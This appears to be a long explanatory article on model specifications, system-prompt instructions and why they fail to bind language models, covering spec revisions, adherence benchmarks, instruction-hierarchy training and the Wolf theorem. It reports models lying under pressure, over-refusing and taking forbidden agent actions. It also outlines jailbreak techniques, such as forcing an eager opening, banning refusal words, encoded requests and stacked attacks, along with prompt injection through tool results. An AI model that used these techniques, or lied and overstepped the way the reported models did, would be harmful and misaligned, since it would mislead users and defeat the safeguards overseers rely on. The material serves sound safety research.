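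On 18 December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17. The model should refuse to take part in sexualised or violent role-play, dangerous activities or efforts to conceal harm. When it sees a credible risk, it should step in early and encourage the teenager to involve a parent or another trusted adult. A teenager may want some of the things the model should refuse, such as help hiding an eating disorder, so the model needs to keep to the principles when the user pushes back. OpenAI presented them as a clearer statement of how it already built products for teenagers. In August 2026, it revised them to clarify what kinds of relationship a model may appear to have with a teenager.

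Developers also remove rules from the spec when models no longer need them, as they do with lines in a system prompt. Earlier versions included advice for models to show their working on difficult calculations. Later models learned to do this in training, and the August 2026 revision removed outdated guidance for models that could not reason before answering.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The change was not a response to one incident. OpenAI explained that models are taking more consequential actions and need good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America reports that new passages cover how a model should use context, such as earlier conversations, to work out what people want. The spec also gives more guidance on the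 side effects of a model's actions. Most of the detailed advice on style has gone, as Constantin (2026) also notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*.

Reactions differed on how much had changed. 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, likened the new version to Anthropic's constitution. Mowshowitz thought the gap between the two documents had, if anything, widened, because OpenAI still states its values as rules of action while Anthropic emphasises character. Mowshowitz found the new spec similar to the old one in practice, with a few exceptions. A new section requires the model to support human oversight, correction and shutdown. The rule on controlling side effects moved from the root level to the user level, so users can now explicitly override it. Mowshowitz also criticised many of the new examples for having obvious answers. If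 so, they are of little use for training or grading a model on difficult cases, where OpenAI has said examples matter most.

When OpenAI published the new spec, it said that its models did not yet fully reflect the spec and that it was exploring new training methods to teach the five values. Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models, published in September 2026, was further from use. It requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around a restriction. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

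### The allegations in Raine v. OpenAI

A lawsuit over a teenager's death depends partly on whether edits to the Model Spec changed ChatGPT's behaviour. Adam Raine, who was 16, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August.

In an amended complaint in October 2025, Adam's parents allege that OpenAI deliberately weakened its rules on self-harm twice to keep users engaged. They say that ChatGPT's earlier guidelines required it to refuse to discuss self-harm, and that the first Model Spec, in May 2024, replaced this with an instruction to let users feel heard and not to end the conversation. They say that in February 2025 OpenAI took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and put them under guidance about taking care in risky situations. They allege that Adam's use of ChatGPT rose sharply after this second change.

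In its answer to the court in November 2025, OpenAI argued that ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death and that he had misused the product in breach of its terms. It said that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help and that he had experienced suicidal thoughts for years before using it.

The published specs show what the rules were on a given date. The February 2025 version, for instance, still barred the model from encouraging self-harm. Only OpenAI's training records and tests of the models could show whether OpenAI used the changed passages to train or grade the versions of GPT-4o that Adam talked to, or whether his conversations would have gone differently under the old wording. The rise in his use is weak evidence that the new wording affected his conversations, because his worsening state of mind could also have caused it.

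Outsiders face the same difficulty with any spec edit. Chan argues in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that developers should publish how they make their models follow their specs and how closely the models follow them.

### How closely models follow their specs

OpenAI publishes some figures on how often its models comply with its Model Spec. Guo and Wolfe's test has 596 short conversations covering 225 clauses of the spec. The grader scores each reply from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counts as compliant. GPT-4o complied on 72% of the prompts, GPT-5 Thinking on 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. GPT-5 Thinking, which scored highest, was also the grader, although researchers had checked the marking notes against human judgements. The test used simple, everyday requests and no adversarial or trick prompts, so the results are weak evidence of how the models behave when users try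 to get round a rule.

*How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* reports a harsher test, in which an automated auditor put models under pressure over several turns of conversation. The test covered about 200 rules each from Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. The violation rate on the constitution fell from 15.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.0% for Sonnet 4.6, and the rate on the Model Spec fell from 11.7% for GPT-4o to 3.6% for GPT-5.2. The researchers worked outside both companies and could not isolate the cause of these gains.

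In *BMMS*, Rhodes and Singer (2026) report less encouraging results for OpenAI. They extracted rules from OpenAI's Model Spec, Anthropic's constitution and nine other documents, and tested each rule with four prompts, from a plain request to an adversarial one. When tested on the rules that their own developers' documents treat as strict, GPT-4o broke them on 58 of 160 prompts (36.2%), Claude Haiku 4.5 on none of 88, and a Claude Sonnet model on 3 of 87.

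Part of that gap comes from differences between the documents. All the models did better on Anthropic's constitution than on the Model Spec, including models from companies that had written neither, and the two Claude models failed about 19% of the strict tests based on the Model Spec. The GPT-4o version tested was also sixteen months older than the version of the spec, so OpenAI could not have trained it on that text. Its score mostly reflects how much the rules had changed since its training, or rules it had never learned.

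GPT-5.5, which came out four months after that spec, is a better test of what training achieves. Rhodes and Singer gave it half of the prompts, the plain requests and the adversarial ones. It broke OpenAI's strict rules on 31.7% of them, about halfway between GPT-4o (41.5%) and the two Claude models (22% to 23%).

These percentages are probably too high as estimates of ordinary behaviour. The extraction often dropped a rule's qualifications, which made the rule stricter than the original. Rhodes and Singer also left out 88 rules because testing them would have meant asking for prohibited content, and models tend to obey such rules most reliably. The percentages also depend on the judge. A Claude model judged the main results, and the researchers had other models mark a sample of the same replies again. GPT-4o's violation rate on OpenAI's strict rules was 35.0% with Claude, 42.5% with an OpenAI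 judge and 22.5% with a Google judge, but the ranking of the models hardly changed.

GPT-4o fails 28%, 11.7% or 36.2% of the time, depending on the test. These failure rates aren't comparable because the studies use different prompts, rules and thresholds, but all three studies show that newer models from the same company follow its spec better than older ones.

The spec may not have caused the improvement. If training on a document taught a model that document's particular rules, the model should follow it better than a competitor's, after adjusting for how hard each is to follow. Rhodes and Singer found differences of only 2.5 to 3.8 points in the expected direction for the Claude models and 2.7 points in the opposite direction for GPT-4o, all too small to distinguish from zero. The companies may instead be getting better at training models that behave well by any reasonable spec. But this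 was a weak test of whether models learn a document's particular rules, because GPT-4o predated OpenAI's document and Haiku 4.5 came out about three months before Anthropic published the current constitution, though Anthropic may have trained it on a draft.

Progress is also uneven across companies, at least on usage policies, which are related to specifications. These policies set a company's rules for its customers and usually forbid using its models for illegal purposes. *Frontier agents don’t comply with standards, even when instructed to* reports a test of 16 models as agents in scenarios that their makers' usage policies prohibited in some respect. All 16 took forbidden actions, at rates from 2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 79% for Grok 4.3.

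### Contradictions and bad wording

Sometimes a model breaks a spec because no reply could satisfy it. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for such cases by generating over 300,000 requests in which two legitimate values conflict. In one, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve IT costs. A model cannot both do the task as asked and give sound business advice.

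Twelve models answered each request. Zhang and colleagues scored every answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each of the two values, and measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the models' scores on whichever value gave the larger figure. They reasoned that models trained on the same unclear rule would interpret it differently. They then checked answers from five OpenAI models against the Model Spec, the only detailed public spec at the time. All five models failed the check on 0.7% of the requests where they largely agreed and on 9.7% of those where they disagreed most. When such different answers all violate the spec, the spec itself is probably at fault. In a summary of the work, Zhang and colleagues reported uncovering thousands of contradictions and ambiguities.

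That count depends on three AI judges, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which were each given the full spec. Any two agreed on about 70% of verdicts, and many of the disagreements came from different interpretations of the same principle. If a developer used a model to grade training answers, the same ambiguity would affect the scores and, through them, the weights of the model being trained.

A clear rule can also do harm if it requires the wrong thing. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models with 2,360 prompts based on documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. When a model from each company judged its own answers against that company's document, the average scores were 82% for Anthropic, 76% for OpenAI and 64% for Google. Most models did badly on OpenAI's rule about preventing imminent harm. The rule required a disclaimer and generic advice, so the judges marked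 models down for explaining how to perform CPR, which could save a life. *SpecEval* attributes this to the rule's wording and warns that developers increasingly use such statements as training signals. If OpenAI had trained a model on that rule with an equally literal grader, the training would have rewarded the model for withholding CPR instructions.

An edit can also turn compliant behaviour into a violation. Under the version of the spec that Ahmed and colleagues used, refusals were normally supposed to be one sentence long, with a brief apology. OpenAI's models did well on this rule, while Anthropic's lost marks for longer explanations. In September 2025, OpenAI replaced that style with "safe completion", which requires more helpful and open replies near a safety boundary. A model that had learned the short refusals would then violate the spec until OpenAI retrained or replaced it.

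## Why does a written instruction not bind the model?

The lamp shop could make low prices impossible at the checkout, where a program compares each price with the catalogue and rejects any that is too low. A system prompt can't do this, because no part of the model compares a reply with the rules. The model takes the rules and the rest of the conversation as input and calculates a probability for every token that could come next, and the software picks one. The instruction "Never offer discounts" makes a discount less likely but does not prevent the model from offering one.

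The customer's message enters the same calculation and can make an offer more likely again. Software often discards the least likely tokens before it picks one, so a patch may prevent offers entirely in ordinary conversations. A different message can still make an offer likely enough to avoid being discarded.

### One input for everybody's text

Older software keeps instructions and data apart. An operating system does not let an ordinary program change its core, and a well-built database treats what a visitor types into a search box as text to look up, not as a command. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argued that language models lacked this separation, and compared the models of the time to an operating system that ran every instruction with full privileges, even one from a stranger's web page.

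Chat models receive markers that show where the system prompt ends and the user's message begins. But the markers are tokens in the same sequence, and they affect the model only as far as it learned to use them in training. Some models have no marker for the system prompt. Google's Gemma-3-27B, for example, has no separate system role, so the software joins the system prompt to the user's message (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, *How Language Models Choose Sides*, 2026).

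The best recent language models have learned to favour the system prompt, but a learned preference can fail on unfamiliar input, whereas the shop's checkout program rejects a low price every time. According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the common diagnosis is that language models have no mechanism for telling instructions from data or for enforcing an order of priority, which is too strong a claim about the best recent models.

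### Competing objectives

A chat model is trained to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These aims are usually compatible, but *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) argues that many jailbreaks work by putting them in conflict, a problem it calls competing objectives.

One class of attack tells the model to begin its reply with words of eager agreement. The model tends to comply because the instruction looks harmless on its own, and training penalises models for refusing harmless instructions. The model then has to continue from that opening. In ordinary text, people who agree eagerly seldom refuse in the next sentence, so the model's general training favours going on to answer. Another class of attack forbids the words usually used in refusals, which makes the model more likely to start an answer than a refusal.

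Wei and colleagues tested this explanation by altering the attacks. When they replaced the eager opening with a plain greeting, the attack lost most of its effect on GPT-4. When they reversed the vocabulary rules to encourage apologies, the other attack stopped working entirely. The content of the instructions therefore mattered, not just the oddness of the request.

A prompt patch can conflict in the same way with the rest of the system prompt. "Never offer discounts" conflicts with "try to close the sale" whenever a customer will buy only at a lower price. Deleting the sales instruction might help as much as adding the ban.

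Wei and colleagues thought larger models would not solve the problem, because the conflict lies in what the training rewards. For example, the method OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of GPT-4, rewarded answers people preferred but also penalised the model for moving too far from its original predictions and for getting worse at predicting ordinary text. Safety training of this kind always trades one aim against another. Wei and colleagues thought a full solution might require teaching human values from the start of general training instead of adding them afterwards.

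### Mismatched generalisation

Wei and colleagues' other explanation, mismatched generalisation, is that safety training covers a much narrower range of text than general training. A model learns from an enormous variety of text and picks up skills that nobody planned, such as reading codes, rare languages and unusual file formats. Its safety training uses far fewer examples, mostly in plain language. The model may therefore understand a request in an unusual form but never have learned to refuse it.

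More capable models can be worse in this respect. GPT-3.5 Turbo usually could not understand harmful requests written in a certain text encoding, so it gave no useful answer. GPT-4 could read the encoding and answered some requests that it refused in plain English. As models gain abilities, developers have more forms of request to cover.

Training against a known attack gives limited protection. Anthropic appears to have trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play, and the model resisted every role-play attack in the test. But it also refused a harmless request in the same format (over-refusal), and other kinds of attack still worked.

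Attackers can also get past safety training by combining techniques. Wei and colleagues' most effective attacks were mostly combinations of simple ones. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests the hypothesis that a model can resist several techniques separately but fail when an attacker combines them, because the combination is unlike anything in its safety training. Developers can't train on every combination because the number of possible combinations grows too fast.

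A prompt patch depends on the model's ability to generalise. Its author writes it in plain language with certain requests in mind, and the model has to recognise when a disguised request falls under it. Even Anthropic's long rule on song lyrics can't cover workarounds that nobody has thought of.

Both explanations are hypotheses about training that Wei and colleagues could not inspect, because OpenAI and Anthropic keep it private. The evidence for them is that attacks based on them worked better than most other attacks at the time. The models are also more than three years old, and developers have since changed their training methods.

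### Training an order of priority

OpenAI responded to conflicts between instructions mainly by training the model to follow an order of priority. Wallace and colleagues trained it to follow lower-ranking instructions that fit the higher-ranking ones and to disregard those that conflict with them. For example, a car-sales assistant should answer in Spanish if a customer asks, but it should not start giving gardening advice. The training had to teach both behaviours because a model that ignored all user instructions would be secure but useless.

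For compatible instructions, the researchers started with a request that had several parts, such as a 20-line poem in Spanish. They used a model to split up the request, then placed the parts at different levels. For example, the language might come from the system prompt and the length from the user. They then trained the model to give the reply it would have given if the system prompt had contained the whole request.

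When instructions conflicted, the model was trained to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking one. In one example, the system prompt asks for the main verbs in some text, and the text contains an order to print a greeting instead. The correct answer lists the verbs, including those in the order. The model was trained to refuse when it could not sensibly carry on with its task.

The researchers needed correct answers to train on. For tasks like the verb list, they generated them by adding a system message that told the model to treat any instructions in the text as data, in effect a temporary prompt patch. They discarded the examples in which the model still followed the hidden instruction, then removed the system message and trained the model on the remaining answers. Amanda Askell described the same process for Claude.

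Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo in this way and compared it with a version that had similar training but no hierarchy examples. Robustness improved most, by 63%, against attempts to extract the system prompt. It improved by more than 30% against jailbreaks, although the hierarchy examples included none. The model trained on hierarchy examples followed harmless instructions almost as well as the other version on most tests, but it did worse on two sets of harmless requests designed to look like attacks.

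They also tested how much a prompt could achieve without the training. They gave the comparison model a system message that stated the order of priority and told it to ignore attempts to override its instructions. The trained model did far better even without the message, and adding it sometimes helped a little more. A statement that the system prompt outranks the user is just more text in the prompt, and it has much less effect on a model that has not learned to act on it.

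The researchers expected that powerful attacks would still succeed. The training also leaves the model to judge whether an instruction conflicts with a higher one. This is easy when a user demands that the model ignore its rules, but harder when a customer politely asks for a loyalty adjustment.

### Tests of the hierarchy

*Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on pairs of contradictory instructions, such as a system prompt requiring at least ten sentences and a user message requiring fewer than five. Given only one instruction, the models obeyed it 75% to 91% of the time. When the two conflicted, average obedience to the system prompt ranged from 9.6% for a Qwen model to 45.8% for GPT-4o mini. Firmer wording helped some models. On the simpler prompts, GPT-4o obeyed the plain system rule 47.0% of the time, and 63.8% when the rule added that the model must always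 follow it.

The models also had preferences unrelated to rank. All six favoured lower-case text over capitals and more than ten sentences over fewer than five. If a patch happens to match such a preference, its developer could easily overestimate the patch's authority.

These results are weak evidence about safety rules, because a user who asks for a short answer is not attacking anyone, and a model could sensibly let users choose the length. But the instructions were clear and the conflicts were obvious, so the low scores show that putting an instruction in the system prompt was not enough to make the model follow it over a conflicting user request.

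In some models the system prompt is a worse place for an instruction than the user's message. Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested eight open models on 41 conflicts over matters such as language and formatting. The models followed the system prompt in 10% to 96% of cases. The researchers also put both instructions in the user's message for comparison. Google's Gemma-4-31B followed an instruction 45 percentage points more often when it came from the system prompt, while Meta's Llama-3.1-8B followed it 29 points less often. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) keeps the wording of each instruction fixed and changes only how it reaches the model. It found that in two families of Qwen models, giving an instruction the system role did not protect it when it came first in the conversation, where a system prompt normally goes.

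Llama-3.1-8B has an internal signal of how it will resolve the conflict. Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity just before it replied, and the classifier predicted which instruction the model would follow with 97% accuracy. A classifier given only the type of conflict and the phrasing of the instructions reached 80%. By altering the internal activity, the researchers raised the rate at which the model followed the system prompt from 13% to 53% on four kinds of conflict. These results suggest that developers could strengthen the hierarchy in ways that a better prompt cannot. They do not show that the model represents who has authority, since any model about to follow one instruction over another must encode that choice somewhere.

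Recent commercial models do much better. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-Benchmark*, tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts between instructions. On average, the models followed the system prompt over the user 84.6% of the time, and the user's task over instructions hidden in tool results 69.6% of the time. GPT-5.4 scored 98.3% and 97.2% on the two tests, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.1% and 100%. Success on one test did not guarantee success on the other, as Grok 4.20 scored 92.7% on the first but 61.2% on the second.

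Compliance also depended on the type of rule. The models stayed within permitted topics 97.1% of the time, but they obeyed a ban on using any tools only 53.2% of the time. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that follows one line of a system prompt will follow the others.

McCauley and colleagues also measured the effect of firmer wording, which developers often try first when a patch fails. They tested resistance to users by comparing a plain rule with one that also told the model to ignore attempts to override it. For prompt injection in tool results, they compared a system prompt with no warning to one with a detailed warning.

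| Model | Plain rule, against users | Reinforced rule, against users | No warning, against tool results | Detailed warning, against tool results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.4% | 100% | 93.7% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9% | 98.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 96.4% | 96.1% | 31.0% | 88.9% |
| GLM 5 | 80.1% | 99.1% | 61.4% | 83.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 70.1% | 88.6% | 28.6% | 40.2% |
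| Qwen 3 235B | 33.1% | 70.6% | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| Average of all 32 | 78.3% | 93.2% | 63.4% | 76.2% |

The same warning nearly tripled Grok's score against tool results but did not improve Qwen's. Longer rules were not always better either. When the system prompt also specified the exact wording of the refusal, the average score against users fell from 93.2% to 85.0%, and DeepSeek's fell from 88.6% to 41.1%. Some of the replies counted as failures may have followed the rule without using the exact wording, since the test required both.

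Users were slightly more likely to get a forbidden thing by asking for it indirectly than by asking outright. Across all the models, compliance with the system prompt was 85.8% for direct requests and 83.1% for indirect ones. For Grok 4.20, the gap was ten percentage points. The request for a loyalty adjustment was indirect.

OpenAI has continued to improve its hierarchy training. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5-Mini on new conflicts between instructions and generated fresh attacks against the model as it learned. Its average score across 16 tests of the hierarchy rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. The researchers say such training is hard to get right because a model may fail a test when it can't follow the instruction at all, rather than because it ranks instructions wrongly, and may learn to pass by refusing too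 much.

The range from under 10% to nearly 100% comes partly from differences between the tests, but models also differ widely within each test. This helps explain why researchers disagree about what system prompts can do. Some papers in a review by Neumann and colleagues reported that stating values explicitly makes unsafe replies rarer, while others reported that models follow values from their training more reliably than values that users define. Both can be true, because the effect of a line in a prompt depends on what the model has learned to do with it.

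### Long conversations

The tests by Geng, Balp-Straffon, McCauley and their colleagues each used a single user message. Real conversations can last for hours, and a system prompt tends to lose influence as they get longer.

One likely cause is that the system prompt can lose influence as a conversation gets longer. To calculate the next token, a model gives each earlier token a weight, called attention, and the weights add up to one. When a customer first writes to the lamp shop, the rule about discounts shares that total with a few dozen other words, but after a long chat it shares it with thousands. Training can teach a model to keep a high weight on the system prompt, but *Constitutional Adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, 2026) cites earlier work that found the weight declining over long dialogues. The paper's own tests on small open models fit this explanation, since a safety prompt gave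 less protection when more unrelated text separated it from an attack.

Lowet and Kurzeja also cite studies in which long stretches of harmless text weakened the safety behaviour that models had learned in training. A model's own earlier output also influences what it writes next, so a small concession early on can make a larger one more likely later.

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025, the month Adam Raine's parents sued the company, that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and can weaken in long ones, because parts of the model's safety training may degrade as the conversation grows. Since this concerns behaviour learned in training, moving a rule from the prompt into the weights does not necessarily stop it from weakening in long conversations.

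A lonely or distressed person who wants nothing forbidden can reach the conditions in which the safeguards are weakest by talking to a chatbot for hours, and someone who wants a forbidden answer can create those conditions on purpose. In 2023, Microsoft addressed both cases crudely but directly by limiting Bing Chat conversations to five exchanges.

### The theorem of Wolf and colleagues

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proved that, under certain assumptions, if an instruction or training makes a behaviour rare without removing it, hostile text can always bring that behaviour out.

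They treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text, one badly behaved and one well behaved:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here P is the probability the model assigns to a piece of text, and P₋ and P₊ are the text's probabilities under the badly behaved and well-behaved sources, respectively. The weight α is that of the bad source before any prompt, and it is tiny in a well-trained model.

The main theorem rests on three assumptions:

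1. The weight α is greater than zero.
2. The bad source really is bad. Every sentence has a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) for the behaviour in question, and the bad source's average score is never above some negative number γ, whatever the prompt.
3. The two sources stay distinguishable. In text from the bad source, each new sentence is on average more probable under the bad source than under the good one, by a margin that never shrinks below a fixed amount β. The margin is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities.

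The theorem then states that some prompt will bring the model's average score as close to γ as an attacker likes. To get within a distance ε of γ, the attacker needs a prompt of no more than about this many sentences:

(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

The proof works by updating odds on evidence. When the model receives a prompt, the odds that it will continue from the bad source rather than the good one become:

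α/(1 − α) × P₋(prompt)/P₊(prompt)

Text that is typical of the bad source makes the second fraction large. Each such sentence multiplies the odds by roughly e^β, so a moderate number of sentences can offset even a very small α. The number needed depends on the logarithm of α, so making the behaviour a thousand times rarer adds only a fixed number of sentences.

A second theorem shows that a hostile prompt can still succeed when the model has a system prompt, and that the prompt length that guarantees success grows roughly in proportion to the length of the system prompt. The theorem treats the system prompt as text from the good source and makes further assumptions, including a limit on how strongly any sentence can favour that source. Wolf and colleagues also proved a version for conversations, in which the attacker has to supply more hostile text to offset the model's own good replies.

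They tested the method on Llama 2 13B, a chat model from Meta. They trained a copy of it to be disagreeable, generated text from the copy, and fed that text to the original. The original's replies turned disagreeable after a few sentences, close to the three sentences the theory suggested. Adding the model's default safety prompt delayed the change by about one sentence.

### A toy calculation

Suppose a model's odds of bad behaviour are 1 to 1,000, a prompt patch lowers them to 1 to 1,000,000, and each hostile message then multiplies them by ten.

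| Hostile messages | Odds without the patch | Odds with the patch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 to 1,000 | 1 to 1,000,000 |
| 3 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1,000 |
| 6 | 1,000 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

The patch raises the number of messages an attacker needs for an even chance of getting a bad reply from three to six. Among a million users who send nothing hostile, it cuts the expected number of bad replies from about 1,000 to about one. The same patch can therefore nearly eliminate a behaviour for users who don't want it, while only briefly delaying those who are trying to obtain it.

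Refusals increase the number of messages an attacker needs. If each refusal halves the odds before the next message, the attacker reaches even odds after four messages without the patch and nine with it, so the patch adds five messages instead of three. If each refusal divided the odds by ten, it would cancel the effect of the previous message, and the attacker would never reach even odds without finding stronger messages.

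A fix can also change the multiplier. Wolf and colleagues estimated that β was five times higher for Llama 2's chat version than for the model it was trained from. This suggests that the training made bad behaviour easier to single out, though they left this as a conjecture. In the toy example, if a fix lowered the odds to 1 to 1,000,000 but raised the multiplier from ten to a hundred, attackers would need three messages, the same as before the fix.

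### What the theorem leaves open

A real model may not meet the theorem's assumptions. If training removed a behaviour completely, α would be zero and the theorem would not apply. But testing can't establish that α is zero, because a model that fails once in a hundred million replies would probably also pass a test of a million.

The assumption that each hostile message adds as much evidence as the last is more doubtful. If each added less, the odds of a bad reply could level off before they reached even. Training on attacks may have this effect, because a model trained on many hostile messages followed by refusals has less reason to expect a bad reply after another one.

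The theorem also guarantees that a hostile prompt exists, but not that an attacker can find it. Wolf and colleagues built their hostile prompts with a specially trained copy of the model. Anyone can do the same with a model whose weights are public, but people who attack a closed model have to search by other means. But the prompt lengths in the theorem are upper limits, so a clever attacker may find a much shorter prompt.

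The definition of bad behaviour is also narrow. The theorem scores one sentence at a time, and the experiments covered disagreeableness and hostility to immigration. A rude sentence is much easier to produce than pages of correct technical instructions, and an attacker who gets past a model's refusals still can't obtain knowledge the model doesn't have.

The theorem assumes a model with fixed weights that attackers and defenders can influence only through text. It does not cover a filter that blocks the reply, a limit on conversation length, or a company that closes the attacker's account. Wolf and colleagues suggest that limiting prompt length could in theory serve as a safeguard.

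The theorem also does not give the weight of the bad source or the force of each hostile message for any current product. Both depend on the model, the behaviour and the wording of the patch, so only tests can show whether a particular patch makes an attacker send three extra messages or three thousand.

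## How well do safety instructions hold in tests?

The simplest way to measure the effect of a prompt patch is to send a model the same requests with and without it. Few published tests do this. Many developers report only the result with the patch in place, or test it together with the model's training and filters, so readers can't tell how much the patch contributed.

Attack success rates also use different units. A rate may be the share of single messages that work, the share of conversations in which an attack works, or the share of forbidden requests that an attacker gets answered after many tries. The last is normally the highest, because a request counts as a success if any one of the tries works.

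### Evidence that safety prompts help

In 2023, Xie and colleagues proposed the self-reminder, which surrounds each user message with text telling the model to behave responsibly. They reported that far fewer jailbreaks succeeded against ChatGPT when it was used. But *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) lists their work among studies that tested defences on a fixed collection of known attacks, and such tests may be weak evidence of how well a defence holds against new ones.

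xAI made a similar claim for a commercial model two years later. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), last updated in August, about six weeks after Grok's antisemitic posts, describes a refusal policy that the company put in the system prompt. The policy instructs Grok to decline requests that show a clear intent to do serious harm, such as violence, fraud or hacking. Another instruction warns the model about jailbreaks. According to xAI, the policy "greatly reduces" the rate of harmful answers and the warning protects against common jailbreaks, because Grok reasons about the policy before it replies.

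xAI tested Grok 4 on a large set of harmful requests and had another model judge whether it refused. The answer rate was 0.00 for plain requests and between 0.00 and 0.01 when xAI added jailbreaks. Grok did worse when it had tools. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of malicious tasks that take several steps, its answer rate was 0.14, or about one task in seven, without any jailbreak. On AgentDojo, which tests whether hostile text can divert an agent from its task, attacks succeeded at a rate of 0.02.

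xAI published no figures for these tests without the prompt, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Grok 4 also had safety training and input filters, and the card does not state whether the filters were running during the tests.

A month earlier, the security firm SplxAI had published a similar comparison, *Grok 4 Without Guardrails* (2025). It describes more than 1,000 attack scenarios against a chatbot for a financial business. The firm tested Grok 4 with no system prompt, with a short one like those it thinks most companies use, and with one that its own software had "hardened". The scores are the percentages of tests passed.

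| Model and prompt | Security | Safety | Business rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, no prompt | 33.78% | 18.04% | 0% |
| Grok 4, no prompt | 0.30% | 0.42% | 0% |
| Grok 4, basic prompt | 90.74% | 98.81% | 86.18% |
| Grok 4, hardened prompt | 93.60% | 100% | 98.20% |

SplxAI sells prompt hardening, so it has a financial interest in these results. Its software also rewrites a prompt after each failure and retests it until the model resists the original attacks. The hardened prompt's scores are therefore weak evidence of how well it resists attacks that the software had not seen.

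The jump from no prompt to the basic prompt is more informative, because that prompt had not gone through the software. Part of the jump occurred because a model with no prompt can't know a business's rules, and GPT-4o without a prompt also scored zero on those. The rise in the safety score from under 1% to almost 99% is harder to explain that way. It suggests that a few lines of text can make a large difference to a model with little restraint of its own, at least against attacks like these. One attack that worked on the unprompted Grok had been public for more than a year. SplxAI did not report results for GPT-4o with a prompt, which would have shown whether a more cautious model gains less.

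The best controlled result from xAI concerns honesty. The *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (September 2025) reports results on MASK, 1,000 questions that pressure a model to contradict its own beliefs. Grok 4 Fast lied in 47% of cases when it reasoned before answering and in 63% when it didn't. xAI then added three sentences instructing it to answer truthfully and to remind users of the truth if they asked for something false. The rates fell to 21% with reasoning and 54% without.

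The same instruction removed more than half of the lies in one mode and about a seventh in the other. This fits xAI's explanation that its prompts work because the model reasons about them. A developer who tests a patch in one mode therefore can't assume it works in the other. xAI left the honesty instruction out of the prompt it deployed and recommended that businesses add it where truthfulness matters.

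xAI placed a fixed safety prompt at the start of every Grok 4 Fast conversation through the API, before any instructions from the business. A model maker can therefore patch the prompt for its business customers as well as for its own app.

### Later Grok models

xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), from November, corrected the earlier results. xAI had described its set of harmful requests as covering six languages, but because of an error it had tested only the English ones. On the full set, Grok 4.1 answered 7% of harmful requests with reasoning and 5% without, before anyone tried a jailbreak. The model was new as well, so these figures do not reveal how Grok 4 would have done in Arabic or Chinese. But its near-zero rates describe English only.

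The table gives the main results from five cards, converted to percentages. Ranges cover different versions of a model, such as with and without reasoning, and different placements of the jailbreak.

| Model | Harmful requests answered | With jailbreaks | AgentHarm tasks accepted | AgentDojo attacks that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4 (August 2025) | 0% | 0–1% | 14% | 2% |
| Grok 4 Fast (September 2025) | 0% | 0–1% | 8–10% | 0–3% |
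| Grok 4.1 (November 2025) | 5–7% | 0–2% | 4–14% | 1–5% |
| Grok 4.20 (April 2026) | 0% | 0–2% | 30% | 33% |
| Grok 4.5 (July 2026) | 1.1% | 0.73% | Not reported | Not reported |

Grok 4.1 answered fewer harmful requests with jailbreaks than without them. The jailbreaks may have been so familiar that they made the model more likely to refuse. Or xAI may have counted only requests that Grok had refused without a jailbreak, since it describes the test as looking for changes from refusal to compliance. In either case, a low rate of harmful answers on this test is weak evidence that the model would resist a determined attacker.

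xAI used an instruction to make Grok 4 more honest, but relied more on training for Grok 4.1. Grok 4 lied on 43% of the MASK questions and Grok 4.1 on 46% to 49%. Moving a rule from the prompt into the weights therefore doesn't guarantee an improvement. The models differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that the instruction worked better than the training.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) shows a gap between chat and work with tools. The model almost never answered harmful chat requests, yet a third of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded, compared with 2% for Grok 4. xAI does not explain the rise. One possible cause is that Grok 4's result came with a warning in the system prompt, while the Grok 4.20 card describes training and mentions no such warning. Such a warning made a large difference to Grok 4.20 in McCauley and colleagues' tests, so its absence could matter a great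 deal.

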